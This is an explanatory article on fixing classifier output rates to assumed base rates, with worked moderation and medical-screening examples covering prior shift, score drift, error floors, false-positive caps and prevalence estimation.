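# Constraining the output distributions of AI systems to match assumed base rates

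## Base rates, output rates and the ways they come apart

Many AI systems sort cases into classes. A filter marks an email as spam or lets it through, a chat assistant answers a request or refuses it, a grading program gives an essay one of five marks. Designers mostly judge such systems case by case, by how often the output is right. They can also put a requirement on the outputs taken together: flag 3% of messages, refuse 1% of requests, give the top mark to a tenth of the essays. A requirement of this sort is a *marginal constraint*. It fixes the overall shares of the outputs and leaves open which case receives which output. (Statisticians call the totals at the edge of a table its margins, hence the name.)

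The share chosen for each class usually rests on an assumption about how common that class is. The constraint can correct a faulty system's output rates if the assumption is sound, but if it is wrong, the system has to misclassify some cases to match the chosen share.

### A moderation queue in numbers

Content moderation is the clearest example. A model reads each message on a platform and gives it a *score*, typically a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the likelihood of harm. The system flags every message that scores above a *threshold*. Bluesky, a social network with nearly 40 million users, handles images this way. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a commercial classifier scores each image for about a hundred visual concepts, and that hand-written rules turn some of those scores into labels. For instance, an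 image gets the self-harm label if its self-harm score is 0.96 or more.

Now take an invented queue of 10,000 messages a day. The platform employs enough reviewers to read 300 of them, so a manager puts the threshold where the system flags 3%. Suppose that someone then checks the whole day's messages by hand and gets these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 160 | 40 | 200 |
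| Innocent | 140 | 9,660 | 9,800 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Two hundred of the 10,000 messages are harmful, so the *base rate*, written π, is 2%. Much of the literature calls it the prevalence or the prior. The *output rate* is the share of cases to which the system gives a certain output. Here it is a flag rate of 3%, and for a chat assistant it could be a refusal rate. The manager's 3% is the *assumed rate*, written q, which is the share that a designer believes or decides should hold. In this queue the output rate equals the assumed rate because the manager made them match, and both exceed the base rate.

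The errors need their own figures. *Recall* is the share of true cases that the system catches, 160 of 200 or 80%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of innocent cases that it flags, 140 of 9,800 or about 1.4%. *Precision* is the share of flags that are right, 160 of 300 or 53%. Recall and the false-positive rate each concern a single row of the table, so the size of the other row does not matter to them. Precision mixes the rows, and a change in the base rate moves it even when the model works exactly as before. One identity ties the quantities together:

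output rate = recall × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π)

With the figures above, the model flags 3% of messages (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.0143 × 0.98 = 0.03). Nearly half of those flags are wrong, even though the model flags only one innocent message in seventy, because 98% of messages are innocent.

A system's output rate can match the base rate even when many of its decisions are wrong. If the system flagged 120 harmful messages and 80 innocent ones, it would miss 80 harmful messages, but its flag rate would still equal the base rate. Damke and Hüllermeier (2026) explain this in *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification under Structural Covariate Shift* by separating two tasks. Classification means labelling each case, and it aims for few false positives and false negatives in total. *Quantification* means estimating the share of each class in a set of unlabelled cases. It requires only that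 the numbers of false positives and false negatives be close to each other, so a poor classifier can be a good quantifier.

The output rate also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the messages. *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse* (2025) scored posts from the network Mastodon with an automated service, the Perspective API, and 7.48% of them counted as harmful at a threshold of 0.5 but only 2.71% at 0.8. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Majumdar, Paul and colleagues asked models that read both text and images to moderate Bluesky posts. Adding detailed enforcement rules to the prompt roughly halved the flag rates. Singh and colleagues judged 27 of 1,000 randomly drawn Bluesky posts unsafe, and Bluesky's own moderation service had labelled only 6 of those and no others. The base rate was therefore 2.7% and the output rate 0.6%, with perfect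 precision and a recall of 22%, though 27 cases support only a rough estimate of recall.

A model's scores have good *calibration* if a share p of the cases it gives probability p are true cases. For example, 70% of all messages scored 0.7 are harmful. OpenAI aims for this in the moderation model it offers developers. Kivlichan writes in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* that the scores now more accurately represent the probability that a piece of content violates policy.

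A classifier's calibration is separate from its ability to rank. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had native speakers annotate 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022 and estimated that 0.29% were hateful. They found no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall, yet about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. If all of those top-scoring tweets were flagged, only about one flag in 22 would be right, because the base rate is so low.

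### How the inputs change

In *prior shift*, also called label shift, the base rate changes while each class looks the same as before, as when a disease becomes rarer. Take a test that detects 99% of infections and wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. Among 10,000 people of whom 1,000 are infected, it gives 990 true positives and 90 false ones, so a positive result is right 92% of the time. If only 100 are infected, the same test gives 99 of each, and a positive result is right only half the time. The World Health Organization accounts for this in HIV testing. WHO (2019) encouraged countries to require three consecutive reactive tests for a diagnosis as the share of positives among people tested falls below 5%, and WHO (2023) notes that the precision of a two-test strategy drops considerably when that share is below 5%.

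Prior shift spoils calibration too. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) point out in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* that a model is calibrated only relative to a particular sample. Suppose 100 messages have a score of 0.5 and 50 of them are harmful. If harmful messages become half as common and nothing else changes, about 25 harmful messages and 50 innocent ones will have that score, so only a third of the messages scored 0.5 will be harmful.

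Pure prior shift requires each class to look the same in both datasets, which is a strict condition. Majumdar and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3.5 on the random Bluesky posts, 2.7% of them unsafe, and on posts that Bluesky had already labelled, 83.7% of them unsafe. Precision rose from 0.55 to 0.88, as expected when unsafe posts are more common. But their figures imply that the model wrongly flagged about 1.5% of the safe posts in the first set and around two thirds of those in the second. The safe posts in the second set were ones that Bluesky's service had mislabelled, and they were hard cases for any moderator. Treating the difference between the two sets as pure prior shift would therefore give badly wrong error rates.

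*Score drift* occurs when changes in the inputs move the model's scores although the base rate has not changed. New slang causes this because people go on insulting each other about as often as before, but with words that were not in the model's training data. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect with 341 pairs of sentences in which a recently coined word replaces an ordinary word with the same meaning. The label should therefore stay the same, but 6 of the 20 models tested changed it in more than 10% of the pairs, and OpenAI's GPT-4o did so in 9.4%. Old words also gain new senses, as "gammon", a word for ham, did when it became a political insult. *HALTT* (2026), which reviews earlier tests, reports that hate-speech classifiers perform much worse on text written long before or after their training data.

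A change of model can change the scores even when the inputs stay the same. OpenAI warns developers in its *Moderation* guide that rules based on its scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the underlying model. In the forum post *Omni-moderation-latest is way too sensitive*, a developer, adharbertwork, complained that daily flags rose from about 10 to about 1,000 in a trial of the newer model. A single post is weak evidence for the size of the effect, but it illustrates the problem.

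The research term closest to score drift is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes while the probability of each class, given the input, stays the same. González and colleagues give the examples of a damaged sensor and Twitter's decision to allow longer tweets. The match is only approximate because the base rate may also change under covariate shift.

*Concept change* is a change in what counts as a member of the class. Suppose a platform that bans abuse of protected groups extends the ban to insults against anybody. The messages are the same, and a model that isn't retrained gives each one the same score, but the base rate rises. This is the hardest change to deal with because, as *Shift Happens* (2021) explains, the relation between inputs and labels has changed in an unknown way. González and colleagues knew of no quantification method designed for it and thought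 that any remedy would have to include further learning, possibly from newly labelled examples.

### What a designer can fix

The most direct approach is a *hard constraint*, which fixes the share of cases that receive a given final decision. For example, a manager might flag exactly the 300 highest-scoring messages out of 10,000. A *soft constraint* instead pulls the average predicted probability towards a target, for example through a penalty during training. That average can be far from the share of messages flagged. If a model gives each of 100 messages a probability of 0.04, the average is 4%, but a threshold of 0.5 flags none of them.

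Both are marginal constraints, since an operator can check them without knowing which messages are harmful. An operator might instead constrain the error rates within each class, for example by requiring a recall of at least 80%, a false-positive rate below 2%, or equal false-positive rates for speakers of two dialects. Checking any of these requires true labels, and the output rate can still change with the base rate. If the number of harmful messages in the invented queue halved while recall stayed at 80% and the false-positive rate at 1.4%, the number of flags would fall from 300 to about 221. Under a hard constraint of 3%, it would stay at 300.

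### Why anyone fixes a proportion

Output rates are often fixed because there are only so many staff to review what a system flags. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. They write that platforms commonly remove posts that score above one fixed threshold, keep posts that score below a second, lower one and send the rest to reviewers. But the flow of posts and the number of reviewers both fluctuate, so fixed thresholds send reviewers too many posts at some times and too few at others. Sending a fixed share of posts keeps the workload steadier, although reviewers' capacity is a number of posts, and the share that number represents changes with the traffic.

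The review budget can matter far more than the base rate. Tonneau and colleagues simulated reviewers who work down from the highest-ranked tweets, and found that Twitter's reported staffing would have prevented only 24.5% of users' exposure to hateful tweets, averaged over six languages.

A known bias in the model is another reason to match its output rate to the base rate. Someone who knows that a system flags too little can lower the threshold until the share looks right. Bluesky's service, at 0.6% against 2.7%, seems an obvious candidate, but a lower threshold would catch only some of the posts it misses. Singh and colleagues examined 36 unsafe posts that the automated pipeline had missed. In 22 of them, a relevant score lay between 0.55 and the threshold, so a lower threshold could have caught them. The other 14 scored high only on visual concepts that no rule used, so changing the threshold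 would not have helped.

A team that moves a model to a new country may have plenty of messages and nobody to label them, but still have a reasonable estimate that about 2% are harmful. The team can use this assumed rate as a partial substitute for labels, either to correct the finished model or to guide further training on *pseudo-labels*, which are the model's own predictions treated as if they were true.

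Sometimes q is a fairness or policy target instead of an estimate. For example, a company may want its image generator to show women in half of its pictures of surgeons, whatever the actual share of women among surgeons, or a school may cap the top mark at a tenth of the class. Such a target cannot be false in the way an estimate can, but enforcing it still moves individual cases from one output to another, and people can disagree about whether the aim justifies those changes.

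### Repair or distortion

Return to the invented queue, leave the model and the threshold alone, and let each kind of change happen to it.

| | Harmful | Flagged | Harmful and flagged | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original queue | 200 | 300 | 160 | 80% | 1.4% | 53% |
| Prior shift: harmful messages double | 400 | 457 | 320 | 80% | 1.4% | 70% |
| Score drift: slang lifts all scores | 200 | 457 | 175 | 88% | 2.9% | 38% |
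| Concept change: a broader policy | 500 | 300 | 220 | 44% | 0.8% | 73% |

Prior shift and score drift both raise the number of flags to 457, and an operator who sees only that count cannot tell them apart. Under a hard constraint of 3%, the operator must raise the threshold until 300 flags remain. This corrects the score drift if the slang has lifted every score by the same amount, because the system then flags the original 300 messages again. After the prior shift, raising the threshold discards correct flags along with wrong ones, just when there is more harm to catch. With the broader policy, the flag rate stays the same, so the system still meets its constraint while recall falls by almost half.

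A fixed proportion can repair or distort a system whose inputs have changed. The result depends largely on whether the base rate has also changed, which is hard to find out without labels, and on whether the scores still rank harmful messages above innocent ones.

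## What a fixed output rate does to errors

A hard constraint ties a system's false positives to its misses, and counting the cases in two ways gives the exact relation. Out of n messages, a system held to a flag rate of q flags nq. Those flags are the harmful messages it catches plus its false positives. There are nπ harmful messages in all, made up of the ones it catches and the ones it misses. Subtracting the second total from the first cancels the caught messages:

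false positives − misses = n(q − π)

In the invented queue of 10,000 messages, the system made 140 false positives and missed 40 harmful messages. The difference of 100 is the number of messages times the flag rate minus the base rate, or 10,000 × (0.03 − 0.02). A better model would lower both counts, but they would still differ by 100 if the flag rate and base rate stayed the same.

### The error floor

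Neither count can be negative, so the total number of errors is at least n|q − π|. A perfect ranker, which puts every harmful message above every innocent one, makes exactly that many. If it must flag 3% of messages when 2% are harmful, it flags all 200 harmful messages and 100 innocent ones to fill its quota. If the base rate falls to 1% and the quota stays at 3%, it flags 200 innocent messages a day, and two thirds of its flags are wrong.

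Ranking mistakes add to the floor in pairs, because under a fixed quota each harmful message that falls below the cut-off leaves room for an innocent one above it. The total number of errors is therefore the floor plus twice the smaller of the two error counts, or 100 + 2 × 40 = 180 in the queue. Better training can reduce the ranking mistakes but not the floor, which can shrink only if q or π changes.

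With more than two classes, the minimum error rate is the *total variation distance* between the assumed and true shares, which is half the sum of the absolute differences across classes. When a class's quota is smaller than its true share, at least the shortfall must be wrongly assigned to other classes, and these shortfalls add up to the same distance. The same arithmetic applies when a rule fixes shares within groups of people or within the domains of a training set.

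If the classes have an order, the error rate in practice can be higher than this floor. Suppose 20% of essays deserve a distinction, 60% a pass and 20% a fail, and a school requires 10%, 60% and 30%. The floor is 10%. But a grading program that keeps the essays in order of quality has to move 10% of all essays from distinction to pass and another 10% from pass to fail, so 20% get the wrong mark. It could reach the floor only by failing essays that deserve a distinction.

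### When the rate is right and the decisions are not

Setting q equal to π removes the floor on errors. It also forces the number of false positives to equal the number of misses, which rarely minimizes total errors.

Suppose 10% of messages are harmful and a system gives each message a score, which can be any number and is not a probability. The scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for harmful messages and on −1 for innocent ones. A score of x is then e^(2x) times as likely for a harmful message as for an innocent one. Innocent messages are nine times as common, so a message is more likely harmful than innocent when e^(2x) exceeds 9, which happens above x = 1.10. Setting the threshold there minimizes errors. The system then flags only 6.2% of messages and gets 7.0% of all messages wrong.

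The system has to lower the threshold to about 0.715 to flag exactly 10% of messages, and its error rate rises to 7.8%. Per 10,000 messages, the lower threshold adds 378 flags, of which 151 are right and 227 are wrong. Most of the added flags are wrong because each added message has only a 32% to 50% chance of being harmful.

Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, derived the general formula for two bell curves of equal width. Write D for the distance between their centres in standard deviations and Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Rearranged to give the flag rate of the classifier with the fewest errors, their result is

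flag rate = π Φ(D/2 − L/D) + (1 − π) Φ(−D/2 − L/D), where L = ln((1 − π)/π)

With D = 2 and π = 10%, this gives the 6.2% above. The gap closes when the two classes are equally common and widens as the curves move closer together. When a class makes up a quarter of cases and the centres are only half a standard deviation apart, the best classifier assigns the label about 1% of the time. The features carry so little information that the majority class is nearly always the better guess.

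A low flag rate can also be a real defect. Leino and colleagues showed that models trained by gradient descent, the standard step-by-step training method, give too much weight to weakly predictive features when training data is scarce. If most of those features point towards one class, the model predicts that class too often, even when both classes are equally common. Removing some of these features from an image classifier eliminated 95% of the mismatch and lowered its error rate. An operator who sees 6% of items flagged and believes that 10% are harmful therefore can't tell from those two numbers whether the model is making a mistake. Closing the gap lowers accuracy if the model is already the best available, but may improve it otherwise.

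The best flag rate also depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false flag. In the two-curve example, flagging exactly the base rate does the least harm if a miss is about 2.15 times as harmful as a false flag. At any other ratio, a different flag rate does less harm, even though the operator knows the base rate exactly.

### Hard and soft matching

A calibrated model's average predicted probability must equal the base rate, but the share of cases it flags can differ. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, prove the equality by putting all cases in a single group, where calibration requires the average prediction to match the share of true cases. In the two-curve example, a calibrated model's probabilities average 10%, while its decisions at a cut-off of 50% flag 6.2% of messages. Both figures are correct because 5.4 of every 100 messages are harmful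 but unflagged.

So a calibrated model already satisfies a soft constraint with the correct q, whereas a hard constraint with the same q usually changes some of its decisions. The soft constraint is a weak test, though. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forecast that assigns the base rate to every case. It is perfectly calibrated and has the right average, but it is useless for making decisions. Under prior shift, the model loses its calibration and its average probability no longer matches the base rate. If π falls to 2% in the two-curve example and nobody updates the model, its probabilities average about 6.7%, which is neither the old rate nor the new one.

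In *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024) compared predicted probabilities with the labels assigned from them in a commercial file of American voters. The file's vendor predicts each person's race or ethnicity and records the most probable label. The researchers checked these labels against self-reports for 6.4 million voters in North Carolina and found that the labels undercounted African-American voters by 28%. Miscalibrated probabilities accounted for 16.3 percentage points of that shortfall, and recording only the most probable label accounted for the other 11.9.

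They then chose labels for all voters jointly, so that the totals matched the model's average probabilities while the individual labels stayed as plausible as possible. By their figures, the wrong totals in the original file implied that at least 7.5% of labels were wrong, and matching lowered that minimum to 3.7%. The actual share of wrong labels rose slightly, from 15.6% to 15.9%. Matching therefore made the errors more balanced between groups without reducing their number, which is valuable for counting voters but of little use for determining one voter's race.

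How a system meets the target affects its errors more than the target itself. Drawing each voter's label at random according to the predicted probabilities gives the same totals on average, but accuracy drops to 77.6%, because even a voter with a 90% probability for one label gets a different one 10% of the time. Joint matching mainly changes the close calls. Dong and colleagues proved that, even with the best possible probabilities, any rule that labels each case on its own does worse than some joint rule, unless it picks the most probable label. Flagging the 300 highest-scoring messages of the day is a joint rule, because whether a message gets a flag depends on the others in the queue.

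### Two changes with the same symptom

Next, we let the inputs change. We keep the two bell curves and the base rate of 10%, start at the threshold of 0.715 that flags 10% of messages, and count a miss as twice as bad as a false flag. With this weighting, the starting threshold almost exactly minimizes the weighted total of errors.

In case A, harmful messages become rarer and π falls to 2%. In case B, π stays at 10% but every score drops by 0.5, perhaps because users have adopted spellings that the model recognizes less well. In either case, the operator can leave the threshold alone or move it until the system flags 10% of messages again.

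| | Threshold | Flagged | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Cost per 100 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.715 | 10.0% | 61% | 4.3% | 61% | 11.6 |
| Case A, old threshold | 0.715 | 5.5% | 61% | 4.3% | 22% | 5.8 |
| Case A, forced 10% | 0.36 | 10.0% | 74% | 8.7% | 15% | 9.6 |
| Case B, old threshold | 0.715 | 5.4% | 41% | 1.3% | 78% | 12.9 |
| Case B, forced 10% | 0.215 | 10.0% | 61% | 4.3% | 61% | 11.6 |

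The flag rate falls from 10% to about 5.5% in both cases, but restoring it helps only in case B. In case A, restoring the old rate raises the cost from 5.8 to 9.6 and leaves only about one flag in seven correct. This is mostly due to the error floor, since a 10% quota with a 2% base rate forces at least 8 wrong labels per 100 messages. The imperfect model at its old threshold gets only 5 in 100 wrong, fewer than a perfect ranker would under that quota. In case B, restoring the rate brings back the original flags, as it did after the slang in the invented queue, and recall rises from 41% back to 61%.

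These verdicts depend on how bad a miss is relative to a false flag, but they hold over a wide range of ratios. Forcing the rate in case A would help only if a miss were about 17 times as bad as a false flag, while forcing it in case B helps once a miss is about 1.4 times as bad. If both errors are equally bad, the drift in case B does some good, because it happens to move the system towards the threshold with the fewest errors, and the error rate falls from 7.8% to 7.1%.

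Leaving the threshold alone in case A is better than forcing the rate, but it's far from the best policy. If a miss counts twice as much as a false flag, flagging nothing would give a loss of 4.0, since only 2 messages in 100 are harmful. With that weighting, a flag is worthwhile only when the probability of harm is above one third. Flores and colleagues correct for prior shift by multiplying the odds that a case is positive by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old. By this correction, a message right at the old threshold had a 32% probability of being harmful before the shift and has about 8% after it, so the old threshold is now too low. The threshold with the lowest loss is now about 1.6, which flags 1% of messages and gives a loss of 3.4. An operator who learned the new base rate and set q to 2% would do nearly as well, at 3.6. The damage in case A comes from the outdated 10%, and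 updating the fixed rate to match the new base rate avoids most of it.

Medical imaging has the same problem with thresholds. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) covers 30 classification tasks and shows that decision rules tuned at one prevalence can give poor decisions at another. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) lists three things that need attention when prevalence changes: the decision rule, the model's calibration, and the way its performance is assessed.

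The two cases suggest that a fixed threshold preserves recall and the false-positive rate through a prior shift, while a fixed rate preserves them through score drift, as long as the base rate stays constant and the scores keep their order. According to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, a threshold set on the scores relies on their values, while one set by the output rate relies only on their ranking. They compared two models over a full range of cost ratios, one that ranked cases better and one that gave more accurate probabilities. When thresholds came from the scores, the model with the more accurate probabilities had the lower average loss, 0.231 against 0.328. When thresholds came from output rates, the model that ranked better had the lower loss, 0.188 against 0.248.

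Breast-cancer screening offers a real example of case B. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) applied a model to mammograms from scanners not seen during development. The model still ranked images well, but its scores had shifted, so the old threshold no longer gave the intended balance between recall and false positives. The researchers mapped the new scores onto the old ones so that the two overall distributions matched. This fixes the output rate at every threshold and needs no diagnoses. On one scanner, recall minus the false-positive rate rose from 0.295 to 0.651. On two others it hardly changed (0.599 to 0.594 and 0.644 to 0.640), and there the benefit was restoring the intended balance between recall and false positives.

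The method worked partly because the base rates were similar. Cancer was present in 2.5% of the images from the original scanner and in 1.8% to 1.9% of those from the new ones, so forcing the old distribution onto the new scores could do little harm. At a clinic where cancer had become much more common, the same procedure would have treated some of the additional high scores as drift and lowered them.

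### Telling the changes apart

An operator cannot tell case A from case B by the number of flags, but the scores contain more information. In the two-curve example, the average score starts at −0.80 and falls to −0.96 in case A and −1.30 in case B. An operator who knew the shape of both curves, and knew that one of these two changes had happened, could tell which one from unlabelled scores alone. Real changes are less clear-cut, and both often happen at once.

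*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) presents a procedure for identifying what has changed in a set of medical images. It compares new data with reference data, using both the model's outputs and general features of the images. If it detects a change, it estimates the new base rate, resamples the reference data to match, and compares again. If the features now agree, it attributes the change to the base rate. If they still differ, the images themselves have changed, and a further comparison of the outputs indicates whether the base rate has changed too.

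Comparing outputs was the more sensitive way to detect a change in base rate. With 250 mammography exams, however, it detected only a quarter of scanner changes, while nearly all the feature-based methods detected at least 80%. An operator who monitors only the flag rate is therefore using the weaker signal for the kind of change that a fixed rate could repair. The researchers also warn that a correction designed for prior shift can badly damage calibration when the real cause is a change in the images.

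Both kinds of rule fail under concept change. Under the broader policy in the invented queue, either rule would have kept the same 300 flags. With 500 harmful messages, misses would exceed false positives by 200, by the identity. Raising the quota to 5% would remove that imbalance, but the model would still rank messages by the old policy, so many of the added flags would go to the wrong messages. *Causality matters in medical imaging* describes the equivalent problem among hospitals that use slightly different grading scales, and concludes that part of the data may need relabeling.

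### Capping the false-positive rate

An operator can also constrain one of the error rates directly. In *Neyman-Pearson classification*, the designer sets a limit α on the rate of one kind of error and then makes the other kind as rare as possible. A moderation system could, for example, flag at most 4.3% of innocent messages and catch as many harmful ones as that limit allows. In the two-curve example, this limit gives the same threshold as before, 0.715.

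The limit concerns innocent messages only, so their share of the traffic doesn't affect it. In case A the threshold stays at 0.715 and the cap still holds. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion*, used this property to find posts about real strikes on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site where censors had deleted many of those posts and so changed the class proportions in an unknown way. A classifier that minimises total errors reacts to such deletions by giving less weight to the rarer class. In their theoretical example, with two equally common classes, it wrongly rejects 8% of the relevant posts without censorship and 36% when censors remove 95% of those posts.

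On the Weibo data, five standard methods missed between 67% and 100% of the posts about real strikes. With a 20% limit on misses, versions of these methods missed between 15% and 20%. The limit applied to misses instead of false positives, but the mathematics is the same with the classes swapped. The guarantee assumes that censors delete posts from a class at random. If they remove the most explicit ones, the surviving posts look different, and the change is no longer pure prior shift.

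If an operator sets the threshold so that exactly 5% of a sample of innocent messages score above it, the true false-positive rate will exceed 5% about half the time, because a threshold that fits a sample exactly is as likely to be slightly too low as slightly too high. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) showed this in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* by simulating the method 1,000 times with two bell curves as far apart as the ones used here. They use the binomial distribution to pick a somewhat higher threshold, which keeps the probability of breaking the limit below a chosen level. With 1,000 innocent scores not used in training, a 5% limit and a 5% chance of failure, the operator lets about 38 of those scores exceed the threshold instead of 50.

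Strict limits need a lot of data. With a limit of α and a sample of n innocent messages, even a threshold at the highest score in the sample gives the required confidence only if (1 − α)^n is no more than 5%. That takes 59 innocent messages for a limit of 5%, 299 for a limit of 1%, and about 3,000 for a limit of 0.1%.

Score drift can break the cap. If every score in the two-curve example rises by 0.5, the threshold of 0.715 flags 11.2% of innocent messages instead of 4.3%. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (Kalan, Neugut and colleagues, 2025) shows more generally that when the innocent class changes, a classifier that met the cap on old data may not meet it on new data. The paper's method combines the old data with a small new sample, and is designed to do no worse than using the new sample alone if the old data are irrelevant. When scores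 fall, as in case B, the cap holds but recall drops.

A cap that the operator keeps re-estimating from fresh samples of innocent messages responds correctly to both changes, whereas a fixed rate and a fixed threshold each handle only one. In case B, a fresh sample would show that only 1.3% of innocent messages exceed the old threshold, and the operator could lower the threshold to 0.215. In case A, the sample would show no change, and the operator would leave the threshold where it is. This method requires a continuing supply of labels, but innocent messages are easy to find when harmful ones are rare, since a random sample consists almost entirely of them.

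When the base rate is very low, fixing the flag rate is close to capping the false-positive rate. With flag rate q and base rate π, the false-positive rate cannot exceed q/(1 − π), because false positives cannot outnumber flags. A system that flags 1% of messages when 2% are harmful can flag at most about 1.02% of the innocent ones, however its scores change. But unlike a cap on the false-positive rate, a fixed flag rate also limits how many harmful messages the system can catch if their number grows.

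Under a cap, the workload still rises with the base rate. If the base rate in the two-curve example doubled to 20%, the same threshold would flag 15.7% of messages instead of 10%.

A cap on false positives does not limit false negatives. With curves this close together, a 5% cap on false positives means missing about 36% of harmful messages, and no threshold that meets the cap can do better. In *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, Rava and Gang (2026) illustrate the problem with COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Limiting one error rate to 25% left the other well above 25%. Their alternative limits both rates by letting the system decline to classify uncertain cases. Each rate is calculated within a single class and counts only the cases the system decides, so the guarantee holds under prior shift. However, the number of undecided cases can change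 with the base rate, and someone else has to decide them.

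## Estimating the base rate from unlabelled cases

An operator whose flag rate has fallen needs to know whether the base rate has fallen too. Labelling a random sample would answer this but costs money, while unlabelled messages are plentiful. Quantification methods try to estimate the new base rate from the unlabelled messages, using the model's scores and labelled data from before the change.

### Correcting the count

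The simplest estimate is the flag rate itself. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, treats this method, called *classify and count*, as a weak baseline that any proper quantification method should beat. The identity for the flag rate, slightly rearranged, explains why:

flag rate = false-positive rate + (recall − false-positive rate) × π

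In the two-curve example, with the threshold at 0.715, the flag rate is 4.3% + 0.569π, where π is the base rate. The model flags 4.3% of messages even if none are harmful, and only 33% if half of them are. The flag rate equals the base rate only when the base rate is 10%, where false positives and misses cancel. When the base rate changes, the flag rate changes by only about 57% as much. In case A the base rate fell by eight percentage points, from 10% to 2%, and the flag rate fell by four and a half.

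Solving the equation for π removes the bias:

π = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

The operator measures recall and the false-positive rate on old labelled data, and the flag rate on new unlabelled data. In case A, the estimated base rate is (0.0546 − 0.0432) / (0.6122 − 0.0432) = 2.0%, which is correct.

Several fields use this formula under different names. Epidemiologists call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which shows that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence and how to adjust it. Quantification researchers call it *adjusted count*. As Moreo recounts, Lipton and colleagues rediscovered it in 2018 and popularized it in machine learning as Black Box Shift Estimation.

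Black Box Shift Estimation handles any number of classes. It uses a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the model gives each label to cases of each true class. The share of new cases that receive a given label must equal the sum, over all true classes, of the class's base rate times the chance that its members get that label. This gives one equation per label and one unknown base rate per class. The equations have a single solution unless the model's labels fail to separate some of the classes. With two classes, this happens when recall equals the false-positive rate, which makes the denominator zero.

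A small denominator magnifies errors. If the operator uses 10,000 messages in case A, the flag rate has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 0.23 percentage points. Dividing by 0.569 increases this to 0.40 points, a fifth of the base rate. Mistakes about the false-positive rate can distort the estimate more. An operator who believes that rate is 4.8% instead of 4.3% gets an estimate of 1.2% instead of 2%. Measuring the false-positive rate on about 1,650 innocent messages still leaves a standard error of half a point, as large as that mistake.

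The formula can even give impossible estimates by chance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (Sipka, Sulc and Matas, 2021) gives the example of a model that labels 80% of each class correctly on average, but happens to put every case in a test sample into the first class. The formula then estimates the shares of the two classes as 133% and −33%. Earlier researchers had suggested cutting such estimates off at 0% and 100%. Sipka and colleagues instead search among the possible base rates for the ones that make the observed labels most likely.

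### When the scores have drifted

In case B, where the scores have dropped but the base rate is still 10%, the operator doesn't know that recall and the false-positive rate have changed. With the old values, adjusted count gives (0.0535 − 0.0432) / 0.569 = 1.8%. This is almost the same estimate as in case A, but the true base rate is more than five times as high. If the operator set the flag rate to 1.8%, recall would fall from 41% to 17%.

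The formula is valid only under prior shift, but the operator wanted to find out whether prior shift had occurred. It also gives wrong estimates under concept change. In the invented queue, the model still flagged 3% of messages after the platform broadened its policy, so adjusted count would still return 2%, although 5% now counted as harmful.

Some drifts can be detected because they produce an impossible estimate. If the scores in case B had dropped by 0.7, for example, the flag rate would have been lower than the old false-positive rate and the estimate would have been −0.4%. Repeating the calculation at several thresholds is a more sensitive check. Under prior shift, every threshold gives the same estimate apart from chance variation, so case A yields 2% each time. Case B yields −4.3% at a threshold of 0, 1.8% at 0.715 and 3.6% at 1.5, and a disagreement this large rules out pure prior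 shift.

But there are drifts that no check of the scores can detect. Suppose 10% of messages are still harmful, but people have learned to write four fifths of them so that the model scores them exactly like innocent messages. The scores then have the same distribution as in case A, and any method that uses only the scores must give the same answer for both. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out more generally in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* that the problem is underspecified without assumptions about the change, because several assumptions may fit the same observations and call for different responses.

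### Reweighting the probabilities

Adjusted count uses only whether each score is above the threshold. A model that gives probabilities supplies more information, but prior shift makes those probabilities wrong. The correction, which Flores and colleagues apply to the odds, follows from Bayes' rule. A message's probability of being harmful equals the base rate times how common such a message is among harmful ones, divided by how common it is overall. Prior shift leaves the middle quantity alone. When the base rate changes from π_old to π_new, the probability of harm is therefore multiplied by π_new/π_old, and the probability of innocence by (1 − π_new)/(1 − π_old). Both are then divided by the same number so that they add up to one:

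p_new = a × p_old / (a × p_old + b × (1 − p_old)), where a = π_new/π_old and b = (1 − π_new)/(1 − π_old)

For example, a model might have given a message a 0.50 probability of being harmful when 10% of messages were harmful. If only 2% are harmful now, the ratio of new to old base rate is a = 0.2 for harmful messages and b = 1.09 for harmless ones, so the corrected probability is 0.16. With more than two classes, the correction multiplies each class's probability by its own ratio, then divides each product by the sum of the products.

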